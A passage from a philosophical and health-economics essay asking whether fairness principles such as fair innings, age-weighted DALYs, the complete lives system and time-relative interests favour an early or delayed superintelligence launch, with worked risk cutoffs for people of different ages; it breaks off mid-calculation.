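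Among other countries, Norway uses absolute shortfall and the Netherlands uses proportional shortfall, according to McNamara and colleagues. NICE may revise its weights, and its *Questions from the public* (2026) mentions a large study of public preferences that could inform them.

NICE designed these weights for medicines, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. If we did apply them, they would give little support to the view that those with the least time left come first. An 80-year-old in average health for 80 has no shortfall, because NICE treats aging and dying at the usual time as normal. An 80-year-old with terminal cancer might qualify, but so would a 25-year-old with terminal cancer, usually with a higher weight. Even if everyone who died during a delay got the top weight of 1.7, the best delay would drop only from about ten years to about six.

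A supporter of faster AI could object to the comparison with other 80-year-olds. If superintelligence could let everybody live for 1,400 years, we might measure shortfalls from that instead. A person with nine years left would then be missing 99 percent of a possible life, and a person with 55 years left 96 percent. By that standard, nearly everyone alive is very badly off, and age makes little difference.

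### Whether an 88-year-old is worse off than a 20-year-old

An 88-year-old woman in England can expect about five more years. If we count only the time left, she is worse off than a 20-year-old man with sixty years ahead. But if we count whole lives, she is better off, because she will have lived about 93 years and he can expect 80.

In *Equality and Partiality* (1991), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues for giving priority to the badly off, and he judges how badly off people are by the quality of their whole lives, from birth to death. This fits how we think about many smaller misfortunes. If a colleague gets a worse office after ten years in the best one, few people would say that he has been treated unfairly. Comparing whole lives also explains why a death at 20 seems so much worse than a death at 88, even though each person loses all the time they had left.

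But comparing whole lives can lead to strange results. McKerlie, in *Justice Between the Young and the Old*, applies equality and priority to parts of lives as well as to complete ones. He imagines a city where old people live in miserable retirement homes while the young enjoy comfortable apartments. Everyone lives in both over time, so their whole lives are equal, but something still seems badly wrong. An old woman who is cold and lonely has a claim to help now, and it would be callous to dismiss it because she had a nice apartment in her thirties.

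Some weight for people's present condition therefore seems right, but this is different from giving weight to how little time they have left. McKerlie distinguishes priority based on a complete life from priority based on how well a person's life is going during a particular period. The second kind would help an 88-year-old in pain, but it gives no special claim to a healthy and contented 88-year-old, because nothing is going badly for her yet. A depressed 20-year-old with sixty years ahead of him may even have a stronger claim than she does.

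The philosopher Frances Kamm calls a similar idea "urgency", a name that suggests people in trouble right now should come first. McKerlie thinks the name is misleading, because his version of the view is concerned with how bad things get for a person, not how soon. Under his version, if we have one dose of a painkiller, we should save it for someone who will be in severe pain later rather than give it to someone in milder pain today.

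The example of the cold and lonely woman therefore supports improving old age, and perhaps hurrying treatments for pain and dementia, much more than it supports the view that people with few years left have a special claim to many more. McKerlie also considers giving priority to basic needs, such as health, comfort and survival. This would protect old people up to a point, but he warns that beyond that point it might neglect them, since they no longer need help with careers or raising children.

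The philosopher Derek Parfit's work on personal identity offers another way to discount the past. Parfit argued that memory, character and other psychological links connect a person's earlier and later selves, and that these links can weaken over time. An 88-year-old may be only loosely connected to the person she was at 20. If so, the good years she had then may do little to make up for having few left now.

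This argument is awkward for anyone who wants to use it in favor of speed. McKerlie notes that, as Parfit recognized, it can weaken the case for priority altogether. If the unity of a life matters less, we may have less reason to ask how any person's life is going and more reason to just add up benefits and harms. The argument also reduces the value of a very long life, the main benefit speed is supposed to bring. A woman with little connection to herself at 20 would have even less to herself at 900, so she has less reason to risk her next five years for a chance of reaching that age.

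A simpler argument for looking forward is that nobody can change the past. An 88-year-old can't use the years she has already had, and she may dread death as much as anyone. But the past can affect what we owe people. Someone who has spent twenty years in prison for a crime he didn't commit has a claim to compensation for those years. And many people who have had long and happy lives would give up a place in a lifeboat to a child.

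Emergency wards can put the most urgent patient first because the others usually lose only time. If seeing that patient first meant a 20 percent chance of killing everyone in the waiting room, no hospital would do it on grounds of urgency. Urgency is a weaker reason to put someone first when doing so endangers the others than when they can wait safely.

Another problem is when to judge who is badly off. Bostrom gives priority according to how people would fare without superintelligence, which makes the old worse off than the young. But a failed launch would leave everyone with no time. A 25-year-old who died in it would have fewer remaining years than an 80-year-old who waited seven years for a safer launch and then died of heart disease. So even someone who cares only about remaining years could say that the worst off are the people a failed launch kills, including all of the young.

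In *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012), the legal scholar Matthew Adler favors judging priority by outcomes, comparing how well each person's whole life would have gone in each possible outcome. On this approach, the 25-year-old killed by the launch does far worse than the man who died waiting at 87. Priority for the worse off would give extra weight to preventing the younger person's death, and so would tend to favor a later launch.

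## The view that everyone is owed a fair innings first

The fair innings view also favors a 25-year-old who might die in a failed launch, but more directly than Adler's approach. It gives priority to people who have not had a normal lifespan, which most of its supporters put at about seventy years. Extinction would deny nearly all young people that lifespan, while delay mostly takes years from people who have already had it.

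### From a last resort to a rule for spending

In *The Value of Life* (1985), Harris set the fair innings argument beside an argument against age discrimination that seems to contradict it. Under the second argument, anyone who wants to go on living suffers the same injustice if others cut their life short, however much longer they would have lived. So if two patients want to live and a hospital can save only one, Harris would normally toss a coin.

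The fair innings argument is an exception to this. As Tsuchiya (2000) explains in *QALYs and ageism*, if a hospital can save only one of two patients, and only one of them has had a full life, it should save the other. Harris called this a "counsel of despair" and hoped such cases would be rare. If both patients have had a fair innings, or neither has, the hospital goes back to tossing a coin. The number of years each patient would gain makes no difference, because Harris counts lives rather than years. He left the threshold vague, asking whether reasonable people would judge that someone had already lived a full life.

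Williams turned this last resort into a rule for dividing up a health budget. He picked out four features of the idea:

- It concerns outcomes, meaning how much health people end up with, and not how they were treated or how much money was spent on them.
- It covers a person's whole life, and not their condition at one moment.
- It expresses a dislike of inequality.
- It can be put into numbers.

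Williams measured the innings in QALYs, since someone who spends seventy years in pain has had less than someone who spends them in good health. He accepted that his rule would discriminate against the old more than a rule of getting the most health for the money spent. In *Inequalities in Health and Intergenerational Equity* (1999), he wrote that reducing inequality in lifetime health would very probably require "systematic discrimination" against older people. He included himself among those who should give way. *One and done?*, a paper on scarce medical resources, quotes his call for "self-restraint by us elderly".

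### Williams's weights in numbers

The weights depend on a person's expected lifetime QALYs, meaning those they have already had plus those they can still expect. *An explorative study of “preferred” health care decision rules* (Oliver, 2009) reports the figures that Williams used for British men in the higher social classes. Williams set the fair innings for British men at 61 QALYs because people would be as satisfied with everyone getting that amount as with the larger but unequal amounts they actually get.

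The formula for the weight is

(61 / expected lifetime QALYs)^(1 + r)

where r measures how much people dislike inequality. Oliver found no widely accepted value for r and so left the exponent at 1, which gives the weights below.

| Age | Expected lifetime QALYs | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.8 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 66.0 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 66.5 | 0.92 |
| 60 | 67.6 | 0.90 |
| 80 | 73.9 | 0.83 |

The expected total rises with age because a man who has reached 80 has already survived the risks of dying younger. Even so, a QALY for the 80-year-old counts only about 11 percent less than one for the 20-year-old. Social class makes a bigger difference. Williams put newborn boys in the lowest classes at about 57 lifetime QALYs, which gives them a weight of 1.07.

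A larger exponent would widen these gaps, and Williams thought the public should decide how large it is. In *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse* (2001), he imagines two groups of equal size with life expectancies of 78 and 73 years. One policy gives everybody two more years. The other gives the worse-off group four more years and the better-off group nothing. If respondents choose the second policy, the researcher reduces the worse-off group's gain to three years, then two, and notes when they switch to the first policy.

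Even a moderate answer implies a strong dislike of inequality. For someone who finds two years for everybody and three years for the worse-off group equally good, the formula implies an exponent of about 15. With that exponent, a QALY for the 80-year-old would count less than a fifth as much as one for the 20-year-old. People may dislike inequality between social classes much more than inequality between ages.

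### What an 80-year-old in a hurry could still claim

Harris and Williams wrote about patients, and neither applied the argument to AI. If we do, the answer to an 80-year-old who wants an early launch depends on whether we use the version with a threshold, the one with a sliding weight, or the one that uses age only to break ties.

With a threshold at seventy, a 25-year-old's claim to reach seventy outweighs the 80-year-old's interest in more life. The view therefore comes close to forbidding an early launch whenever speed adds to the risk for younger people, because deaths after seventy aren't counted in the comparison. It would still allow an early launch if that were safer for the young than waiting, and the old could then benefit too.

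A strict version of this view is hard to accept. Raising the risk of extinction by one in a million would cause about 7,500 expected deaths among people under seventy. If only the old stood to gain from speed, a strict threshold would mean letting millions of them die to avoid that small risk. Harris's version commits him to much less, since he meant it for a choice between one patient and another.

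A threshold also doesn't help choose between people on the same side of it. *The badness of death and priorities in health* compares six groups, from fetuses to 70-year-olds, and lists fair innings as a reason for saving every group except the oldest. Fair innings therefore can't settle a disagreement between a 25-year-old who would like to wait two decades and a 60-year-old who would like to wait five years. Both agree that some delay is worthwhile, because on Bostrom's figures American men should not prefer an immediate launch until their early seventies, which is also about when the innings ends.

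The sliding weight discounts the 80-year-old's claim without dismissing it, and the size of the discount depends on which lifetime total the formula uses. The table uses the total each person can normally expect, but Tsuchiya points out that when a patient's life is at stake, the relevant total is what the patient would have without treatment. A sick young woman gets a large weight because she would otherwise die far short of her innings, and her youth alone would not be enough. Similarly, a 25-year-old killed by a failed launch would have had at most 25 QALYs, for a weight of about 2.4, while an 80-year-old would have had about 67, for a weight of 0.9.

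The 80-year-old may still have the stronger claim, because he could have more at stake. One example is the ten-year delay that cuts the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent, assuming that everyone who survives a successful launch lives for 1,400 more years. If every year counts equally, an 80-year-old man loses about three times as many years from the delay, on average, as a 25-year-old man gains. Williams's formula narrows the gap, partly because it gives little weight to the later centuries. The year from age 800 to 801 counts less than a tenth as much as the year from 61 to 62. With an exponent of 1, the older man's loss is still about twice as large as the younger man's gain, but with an exponent of 2, the gain is about a quarter larger than the loss.

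So even with a mild sliding weight, a 25-year-old's interest in waiting may not outweigh an 80-year-old's interest in speed. The result for society would favor waiting more than this comparison suggests, because the world has many more 25-year-olds than 80-year-olds.

The weakest version of the fair innings view uses age only to break ties. *Systemising triage*, a review of guidelines for rationing intensive care during the COVID-19 pandemic, found the idea in only a few of them. In Australia and New Zealand, if two patients ranked about equally on medical grounds, the guidelines favored the younger one, who had lived through fewer stages of life. Canada and Pakistan had similar guidelines. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected the idea, and the Spanish ministry considered it a violation of equal human dignity.

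A tie-breaker would leave the 80-year-old's claim at full strength unless two policies were otherwise equally good. If a year's delay reduced the risk of extinction by exactly the 0.8 percentage points needed to break even, a tie-breaker would favor the delay. Nobody can estimate extinction risk to within a percentage point, so if we treat policies as tied whenever we can't tell which is better, the tie-breaker could decide many cases.

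### Two patients who will both die at 30

Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. The example is a good test for all three versions. He uses it against the measure he calls "life years already had", which would shift priority toward the young and so favor a later launch, though priority for the poor and the sick might still favor an earlier one overall.

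The example does seem to refute that measure, since the 10-year-old isn't worse off than the 20-year-old. He was just born later.

A threshold at seventy passes the test because neither patient would reach it even with the therapy. Harris would therefore toss a coin, which fits Bostrom's judgment that their claims seem equal. Williams's sliding weight also passes, since both patients would die at 30 without the therapy and both would gain 20 years from it.

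The tie-breaker fails as the Australian and New Zealand guidelines state it. Bostrom's two patients are equal in every other respect, so the dose would go to the 10-year-old because he has lived through fewer stages of life. The tie-breaker would pass if it compared the ages at which people would die instead of their current ages. The philosopher Michael Lockwood's reason for putting younger patients first suggests this change. Tsuchiya reports his view that it is inequitable for one person to die early while another, who has already had more life, gets even more. Neither of Bostrom's patients is in that position.

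*Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation* makes the same correction, arguing that the principle concerns a patient's expected age at death, not their current age. It quotes the philosophers Kappel and Sandøe, who compared extending old people's lives instead of young people's to "giving money to the rich instead of the poor". Bostrom's two patients are equally badly off by this standard.

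Bostrom thinks total lifespan is a more plausible measure than years already lived, but he believes using it would favor speed. Young people in rich countries can look forward to decades of medical progress, so he expects them to live longer in total than people who are now about 80. Giving priority to those with the shortest lives would then mostly favor older people, who want an early launch. In poor countries he finds the effect unclear because so many children die in infancy.

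Williams's figures support the opposite conclusion, since expected lifetime QALYs rise with age. They differ because they leave out future medical progress. American life tables also leave it out, and they imply that a man of 25 will die at about 77 and a man of 80 at about 88 or 89. Progress would have to add more than 11 years to the younger man's life, or over two years for every decade he has left, before he could expect the longer life. That could happen without superintelligence, but we shouldn't take it for granted.

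This disagreement is about how long people would live without a launch. If we judge by outcomes instead, as Adler does, the shortest lives are those of the young people killed by a failed launch.

### When the people who die waiting are also young

Supporters of speed can accept the fair innings view and still have a strong reply: many of those who die during a delay are young. A child with leukemia or a 30-year-old with tuberculosis may miss most of a normal life, and a successful launch might save them. They are very likely to lose their innings, while a healthy 25-year-old faces only a chance of losing his. On Williams's formula, someone dying at 20 gets a weight of about three. The fair innings view therefore seems to make speed more urgent.

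This is a good answer to anyone who sees the choice as simply young against old. But a failed launch would kill these patients too, along with everyone else their age, so we need to compare the numbers on each side.

Suppose that 7.5 billion people are under seventy and, as a round figure, that half of the 62 million who die each year are too. The extinction risk again starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If we count only people under seventy, as the threshold version requires, the first year of waiting saves 150 million lives in expectation, while 31 million die. The expected number of lives saved by another year of waiting falls to the number of yearly deaths after about 16 years, compared with about ten when everyone counts.

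Changing the share of young people among the dead has a limited effect on the best delay. Even if all 62 million were under seventy, it would only return to about ten years. The reply can cancel the extra caution the threshold adds, but it can hardly make the best launch date any earlier than it is when everyone counts equally. Because these sums count lives instead of years, they don't depend on how much longer people would live after a successful launch.

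They do depend on how much a delay reduces the risk. With the threshold, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, half the cut needed when everyone counts. Someone who agrees with Barnett that delay would achieve almost nothing should still want speed, and could honestly say they wanted it for the sake of the young.

The case for waiting also gets weaker with time. Today's 60-year-olds will have had their innings in ten years, and in seventy years the same will be true of everyone now alive who survives that long. If we count only existing people, this version of the view supports a long delay but not a permanent ban. However, children born in the meantime will exist by then, and they will be owed an innings too.

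### Why seventy, and whether the number matters

Any threshold separates people who are almost the same age, and it is hard to see why a man of 69 should have a strong claim to more life and a man of 71 a weak one. Harris thought it "invidious" to save one person over another just for being slightly younger. Tsuchiya notes that the same criticism applies to Harris's own threshold, which could condemn someone for being slightly too old.

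Davies (2023), in *Healthcare Priorities*, argues that there is no age by which everyone has had a full life and no one had one much earlier. If we choose seventy because the luckiest or the average person has had a full life by then, many other 70-year-olds have not. If we choose an age by which even the unluckiest have had one, the luckiest will have had theirs decades earlier. Davies, writing at 34, says that if he died that day, his life would have been no worse overall than the lives of some people over seventy. Long lives can go badly because of poverty, racism and disability discrimination, among other reasons.

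Williams's version does better here because his weights change gradually with a person's lifetime total of QALYs, rather than jumping at a particular birthday. The exact length of the fair innings makes no difference when we compare two people, because it cancels out of the ratio of their weights. With an exponent of 1, someone heading for 30 QALYs has twice the weight of someone heading for 60, whether the fair innings is 61 QALYs or 500. We still have to choose the exponent, and that choice matters a great deal.

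Using QALYs also answers part of Davies's objection, since a 75-year-old who has been ill all his life may have had fewer of them than a healthy 60-year-old. It doesn't answer the rest, because someone can be perfectly healthy and still have had a miserable or unjust life.

Whether the number cancels out matters especially for AI, because a successful launch could change what counts as a normal life. Hazra, Gulliford and Rudisill (2017), in *‘Fair innings’ in the face of ageing and demographic change*, already see a difficulty in how life expectancy changes from one generation to the next. Bostrom says the fair innings would presumably rise to 500 years if people normally lived that long. In this respect the fair innings view differs from the complete-life view, which holds that years beyond about seventy add little value to a life however long other people live.

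If superintelligence made a 1,400-year life normal, nobody alive today would have had a fair innings. A supporter of speed could then say that society owes the 80-year-old more life too, so the threshold would no longer favor the young. The natural response is that the fair innings view concerns being cheated of what other people get, and an 80-year-old who dies before a launch has had as much life as almost anyone in history. It would be strange to say that he missed his fair share because people born later might live for centuries, although he might well feel that way if he died a week before the launch.

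### Men, women and equal lifespans

Women live longer than men in most rich countries. Tsuchiya and Williams (2005), in *A “fair innings” between the sexes*, note that women in the lowest social class often live at least as long, on average, as men in the highest. Women also have more illness, particularly in old age, but not enough to cancel their advantage. A consistent fair innings rule would therefore give men's health more weight than women's, which many people would find hard to accept.

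This is a difficulty for health services, but it barely affects when AI should be launched. An American woman of 25 can expect to reach 82 and a man of the same age 77, so with an exponent of 1 his years would count about 6 percent more than hers. The best wait for him is also a few years shorter, so giving his years more weight would bring the launch forward very slightly.

Another objection applies to versions that hold that everyone's life should be the same length. Wagland, in *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, points out that if it is unfair for some people to die young, it would also be unfair for others to live too long, which might seem to justify killing people who had outlived their share. Harris raised a similar problem for the rule that the younger patient always comes first. Saving a 20-year-old instead of a 40-year-old may create a larger inequality than the one the rule was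 meant to correct, if the 20-year-old then lives to 90.

A strict egalitarian might object even to a successful AI launch, because people who died at 85 just before it would have lived only a tiny fraction as long as the survivors. Giving everyone short lives would remove this inequality but make nobody better off. A prioritarian version avoids the problem because it gives extra weight to people with short lives without counting other people's long lives as bad.

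### Rival ways to correct the QALY

Other health economists agreed that simply adding up QALYs could be unfair but wanted to fix it differently. Johannesson (2001), in *Should we aggregate relative or absolute changes in QALYs?*, asked whether to count changes in proportion to what people have. The choice greatly affects how much age matters. Extinction would take nearly eight times as many QALYs from the average 20-year-old in England as from the average 80-year-old, but it would take 100 percent from both. If we count the proportion of future QALYs lost, as NICE's proportional shortfall does, neither age nor whether someone has had a fair innings affects the comparison.

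Erik Nord and two colleagues were mainly concerned about disabled people, whose extra years count for less if their quality of life gets a lower score. They proposed counting each extra year of a disabled person's life as a full year, provided the person would rather live in that condition than die. Johannesson objected that this could conflict with what patients want for themselves. A patient might prefer nine years in full health to ten years with a disability, but the proposed rule would rank the ten years higher. *The value of life* (Nord, Menzel and Richardson, 2003) replied that the inconsistency was a much smaller problem in practice than Johannesson suggested, and that his own model didn't remove it.

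Williams answered both Nord and Johannesson in *The 'fair innings argument' deserves a fairer hearing!* (2001). The fair innings approach accounts for disability by giving a larger weight to any further QALYs for someone who has been disabled for life, because that person has had fewer QALYs.

In his other article of that year, Williams argues that a health agency that wants to reduce inequality can't value every year of life the same. He also thinks it isn't enough to say that "a balance has to be struck", because the public is entitled to know what the balance is. He would set it by the preferences of the median person, the one in the middle when everybody is ranked by how much they care about inequality. This is a sensible way to set a health budget, where people can complain and the agency can revise the weights next year. It is less reassuring for a launch, since a mistake about the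 weights could be impossible to correct.

Nord also distinguishes life-extending treatment from the relief of suffering, and someone might accept limits on only the first after a fair innings. This would preserve part of the 80-year-old's case for faster AI, because his interest in a cure for arthritis or dementia would keep its full weight even if his interest in living to 200 had to wait.

### Later critics and defenders

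Rivlin (2000), in *Why the fair innings argument is not persuasive*, raises several objections, one of which rests on the difference between unfairness and misfortune. If a young woman dies of a rare cancer, nobody has necessarily wronged her, so it isn't obvious that others should give up treatment to make up for it. The objection is weaker for AI. A young woman killed by a failed launch would have died because other people chose to risk her life, which is much easier to call unfair.

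In *Fair Innings*, Bognar (2015) examines several defenses of the view, which he states as the claim that it is "not impermissible" to give lower priority to policies that mainly benefit the elderly. This is weaker than saying that the young must come first, since it would allow a government to delay a launch for their sake but not require it to.

In Bognar's own prioritarian defense, a patient's claim to more life is weaker the longer the patient has already lived. This works well when both patients will die today without treatment, because their current ages would then be their ages at death. In Bostrom's example, current age and age at death differ, so Bognar's principle would need the same correction as the tie-breaker. *Fair Innings and Time-Relative Claims* (2015) accepts the principle as one of the strongest arguments for rationing by age but treats it as incomplete, since people may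 also have claims based on how their lives are going at a particular time.

Bognar has also suggested, in reply to Davies, that perhaps it doesn't matter that some old people have had bad lives, as long as everybody had a reasonable chance of a good one. Davies answers that many people never had that chance. He thinks the evidence supports higher priority for the young much better than it supports lower priority for the old. He thinks it may support higher priority only for children, because anyone who dies in childhood is clearly among the worst off. Applied to AI, even this narrow version would give special weight to the roughly two billion children under 15 whom extinction would kill, and to the children who die during a delay.

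Defenders of age limits often point out that everybody who is old was once young. Unlike a rule based on race or sex, an age limit benefits a person early in life and disadvantages the same person later. But this argument only works if the rule stays in place for a whole lifetime, and a launch of superintelligence happens once. Today's 80-year-olds never benefited from a policy of delaying AI for the sake of the young, since there was no such AI to delay when they were 25. They did, however, live their first seventy years without anyone exposing them to this particular risk, which is what today's 25-year-olds are asking for.

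## The view that years are worth more at some ages than at others

Age-weighting makes a year lived at 25 worth more than a year lived at 80, whoever lives it, whereas a fair innings depends on how much life a person has already had. Health statisticians added age-weighting to one of the most widely used measures of disease and later removed it. Philosophers have other reasons for thinking that death is worse at some ages than at others. The complete-life view goes furthest, holding that years beyond about seventy add little value.

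### Age weights in the Global Burden of Disease studies

The Global Burden of Disease studies estimate how much healthy life the world loses to each illness and injury. They count losses in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death or to illness. Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, set out the method, which weights each lost year by the age at which the person would have lived it. The formula is

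weight = 0.1658 · x · e^(−0.04x)

where x is age in years. The weight starts at zero at birth, peaks at 1.52 at age 25, and then slowly declines. It is 0.68 at age 5 and 0.54 at age 80. Between the ages of about 9 and 55, a year counts for more than an unweighted year would.

Murray's reason was that children and old people depend on the adults in between. If a 30-year-old mother is bedridden for a year, her children and parents suffer too, so society loses more than if an 80-year-old were bedridden. A World Health Organization guide, *The Global Burden of Disease concept*, adds that several studies found a broad public preference for years lived by young adults, although not all studies found this, and those that did differed on how strong the preference was.

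The guide calls age weights the most controversial value choice in the DALY. Some critics think every year of life has equal value, and others think the weights don't match what the public believes. Murray and Acharya replied that the weights treat nobody unfairly, since everyone potentially lives through every age. The public's views may also depend on the respondent's age. *The value of health at different ages* (Tsuchiya, 2001) reports interviews in which younger respondents mostly valued health less the older the patient was, while older respondents valued health in middle age most.

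A deeper objection is that the argument for the weights would also justify giving extra weight to people who earn a lot or who care for others, as Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) point out in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*. A Seattle committee did something similar in the 1960s when it favored parents and churchgoers in rationing dialysis machines. One criticism was that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with kidney failure".

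According to *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs*, a World Health Organization page, the original Global Burden of Disease study for 1990 used age weights, the study for 2001–02 left them out, and the update for 2004 brought them back but also published figures without them. The 2010 study dropped them, along with the 3 percent yearly discount on future health.

### Whether a rejuvenated 80-year-old counts as 80

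Murray designed the weights to compare diseases, so using them for superintelligence is an extrapolation. The table applies the weights to American boys and men, assuming that a successful launch gives everyone Bostrom's 1,400 years. It leaves out the 3 percent discount. The cutoffs apply to a choice between launching now and never launching.

| | Age 5 | Age 25 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a year at this age | 0.68 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
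| Weighted years left without AI | 80 | 55 | 4 |
| Weighted years left after a successful launch | 99 | 74 | 17 |
| Risk cutoff | 19% | 26% | 77% |

The 5-year-old's current year has less than half the weight of the 25-year-old's, but the child would still lose more if everyone died, because nearly all of his most valuable years are ahead of him.

The weights also give almost no value to years lived at very old ages. A year lived at 200 counts about a hundredth as much as an ordinary year, so an 80-year-old who became immortal would gain fewer than 14 weighted years. This is why the cutoffs are much lower than the 96 and 99 percent that Bostrom's simplest model gives for people aged about 25 and 80. A typical death during a delay loses roughly half as many weighted years as a typical death in an extinction, because the people who die during a delay are mostly older. A year's delay would then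 be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points, instead of the 0.8 needed when everyone counts equally.

All of this assumes that we weight years by age since birth. If the medicine gives everyone the body of a 25-year-old and we weight their years as we would a 25-year-old's, each year after the launch counts 1.52 for as long as they live. The cutoffs then rise back above 95 percent at all three ages.

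The second reading fits Murray's reason better. An 80-year-old who can work, raise children and look after her friends is no more dependent than anyone else. And if AI did most of the work of supporting people, there would be little reason to give extra weight to the years of the adults who do it now. So someone who accepts age-weighting for health statistics doesn't have to be more cautious about AI.

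### Why the complete lives system puts a 25-year-old before a child

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel also give priority to young adults, in what they call the complete lives system. They designed it for resources such as donor hearts and flu vaccines, where treating one patient means refusing another. It favors younger patients, patients who will live longer if treated, and policies that save more lives. It uses a lottery when patients are roughly equal, and in a public health emergency it may favor people who are needed to save others.

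Under this system, people between about 15 and 40 get the best chance of treatment, and infants and old people get a lower chance. The curve looks like Murray's, but Persad and colleagues think a year is equally valuable to everyone, old or young, and that fairness requires sharing years out. Their system is therefore closer to the fair innings view.

They give adolescents priority over infants, who have had the least life of all, because adolescents have already received years of care and education that would be wasted if they died. Adolescents also have developed personalities and long-term plans, and need a full life to carry those plans out. Most people do seem to think that the death of a 20-year-old is worse than the death of a two-month-old baby. But the argument is less convincing for a 5-year-old, who has a personality and plenty of plans, and isn't at fault for having had less schooling.

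Even people who agree about the ranking dispute the reasons for it. In *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) replied to two critics, Kerstein and Bognar, who also put adolescents before infants but for a different reason. Kerstein and Bognar also wanted priority for the sickest patients, which the complete lives system excludes.

Whether a 5-year-old or a 25-year-old ranks higher matters less for AI than it does in a hospital, because a failed launch would kill both and both do better to wait. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about 19 years for a 25-year-old man and roughly 25 years for a 5-year-old boy. If we used the priority curve to settle this small disagreement, it would favor the man today. But in 19 years the boy will be 24 and near the top of the curve, while the man will be 44 and past it. Ranking people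 by their current age therefore works for allocating a donor heart today, but much less well for choosing a launch date decades away.

The 80-year-old gets the lowest priority of the three, though the system includes a lottery partly so that everyone has some chance of being saved. A hospital using this system would give a scarce heart to the 25-year-old, and by analogy a government would give more weight to his interest in waiting. But Persad and colleagues are wary of extending the system even to health care as a whole, and AI is much less like organ transplantation than the rest of health care is.

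### Time-relative interests

The philosopher Jeff McMahan gives another explanation of the difference between infants and young adults. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), he argues that how much a death matters for the person who dies depends on how much good life they lose and how closely they are connected to the person who would have lived it. These connections are psychological, such as memory and character, and Parfit thought they could weaken over time. McMahan calls the result a time-relative interest, because it is the interest someone has at a particular time in what happens to them later.

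An infant who dies loses the most years, but she has almost no mental connection to the adult she would become, so her time-relative interest in that adult's life is weak. A 25-year-old and an 80-year-old both have a strong connection to their futures, but the 25-year-old's future is longer, so she has the most to lose of the three.

Suppose people could live for centuries, and that an adult's connection to their future self fades by 2 percent a year and a 5-year-old's by 5 percent. We can then weight each future year by the connection that remains. Both rates are invented, and a real child's connections would become stronger as he grew up.

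| | Age 5 | Age 25 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in life without AI, in years | 19 | 31 | 8 |
| Interest in life after a successful launch, in years | 20 | 48 | 48 |
| Risk cutoff, launching now or never | 3% | 35% | 84% |

The 25-year-old loses the most in an extinction, but the 80-year-old gains the most from success, 40 years compared with 17, because the account ignores how long anyone has already lived. Time-relative interests therefore put the young first for ordinary deaths, but not clearly for a launch that could make everyone young. They also make all three people more cautious than the simple sum of years would, because the connections fade over the centuries.

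McMahan thinks that people with developed minds are owed equal respect, so he doesn't conclude that killing an 80-year-old is less wrong than killing a 25-year-old. He uses time-relative interests to explain the wrongness of killing only for beings without developed minds, such as fetuses.

### When a prudent person would take the gamble

The philosopher Norman Daniels starts from a single life instead of a conflict between people. As Tsuchiya explains Daniels's prudential lifespan account, we should imagine someone who has a fair share of health care to spread over their whole life and must decide how much to use at each age. A prudent planner would spend more on reaching a normal lifespan and less on extending life beyond it, because most people's plans, whatever they are, fit into a normal lifespan better than into one half or twice as long. On this account, a hospital that favors the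 young treats each person as they would have chosen to treat themselves.

Applied to AI, this becomes a question about when in life to take a dangerous bet. Suppose each of us could choose the age at which we faced a one-off 20 percent risk of death in return for a chance of living for centuries. Daniels's planner, who mainly wants to complete a normal life, would leave it until their seventies. They would not choose to face it at 5 or 25. (A planner who simply wanted as many years as possible would take the bet much sooner, because dying in a car crash at 40 would mean missing out on the centuries.)

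In reality nobody can choose, because a launch reaches the 5-year-old, the 25-year-old and the 80-year-old on the same day. It comes at the right stage of life for the 80-year-old and much too early for the other two. Daniels's account would therefore support protecting the two younger people, but it doesn't justify the 80-year-old's loss, because a launch happens only once. The argument that everybody old was once young fails to justify that loss for the same reason.

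Daniels also argues from scarcity. In a hospital, extending old people's lives uses resources that could have stopped someone else dying young. If AI medicine became cheap, giving it to an 80-year-old would take nothing from a 25-year-old. Their interests would conflict only over the danger of the launch, and once a launch had succeeded, Daniels's reasoning would give no grounds for withholding the treatment from anyone.

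### Callahan, Emanuel and the "full cup"

The complete-life view holds that extra years at the end of life aren't worth much, whereas Daniels's planner gives them up because they cost too much. The complete lives system has a similar name and shares an author with one statement of the view, but it treats years as equally valuable at every age.

The bioethicist Daniel Callahan came close to the complete-life view in *Setting Limits* (1987). He thought that most people have had a full biography by their late seventies or early eighties, and that medicine should try to prevent death before that age but afterwards should relieve pain and suffering without trying to prolong life. One of his reasons, in Tsuchiya's account, was that medicine can never abolish disease and death, so a society that keeps pursuing new treatments will spend more and more for small gains. A superintelligence that cured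 aging would undermine much of that argument, but not his other point, that living longer is not the only way to live better. Like Nord's distinction between extending life and relieving suffering, Callahan's rule would leave an 80-year-old with a strong claim only to relief.

Ezekiel Emanuel, who developed the complete lives system with two others, gave a more personal version of this view at 57, in a 2014 essay for *The Atlantic* called "Why I Hope to Die at 75". He wrote that by 75 he would have loved, worked and seen his children grow up, and that people who live much longer usually become slower, weaker and less creative. He planned to stop accepting treatment meant to prolong his life once he reached 75, but not to end it himself.

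Bostrom calls the general idea the "full cup". A person is like a cup that life fills up by about seventy, and there is little point in pouring after that. He thinks that accepting this would make the best launch date significantly later, for four reasons:

- A successful launch would be worth less, since most of the years it adds come after seventy. Better quality of life would still count.
- The young would be worse off than the old, because they might never fill their cups, so a prioritarian would give their interests more weight.
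- An early launch would be a bigger threat to the young, because it could stop them from reaching an age that most of them would otherwise reach.
- The old would have little to lose from a failed launch, so this extra harm would fall only on the young, which would give a prioritarian even more reason to favor them.

### A young person's risk cutoff if years past seventy count for nothing

We can put rough numbers on this by taking the view literally. A 25-year-old has 45 years to go before turning 70. Some people die on the way, so the average is about 42. If a successful launch kept everyone's mortality hazard at the lowest level Bostrom gives for healthy 20-year-olds, the average would be about 44.5. Everything after that counts for nothing. The cutoff for launching now or never is then

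1 − 42/44.5 ≈ 6%

compared with about 96 percent when all years count. The 25-year-old would be risking 42 years to gain two and a half.

If life after the launch is also twice as good, the 44.5 years are worth as much as 89 ordinary ones, and the cutoff is

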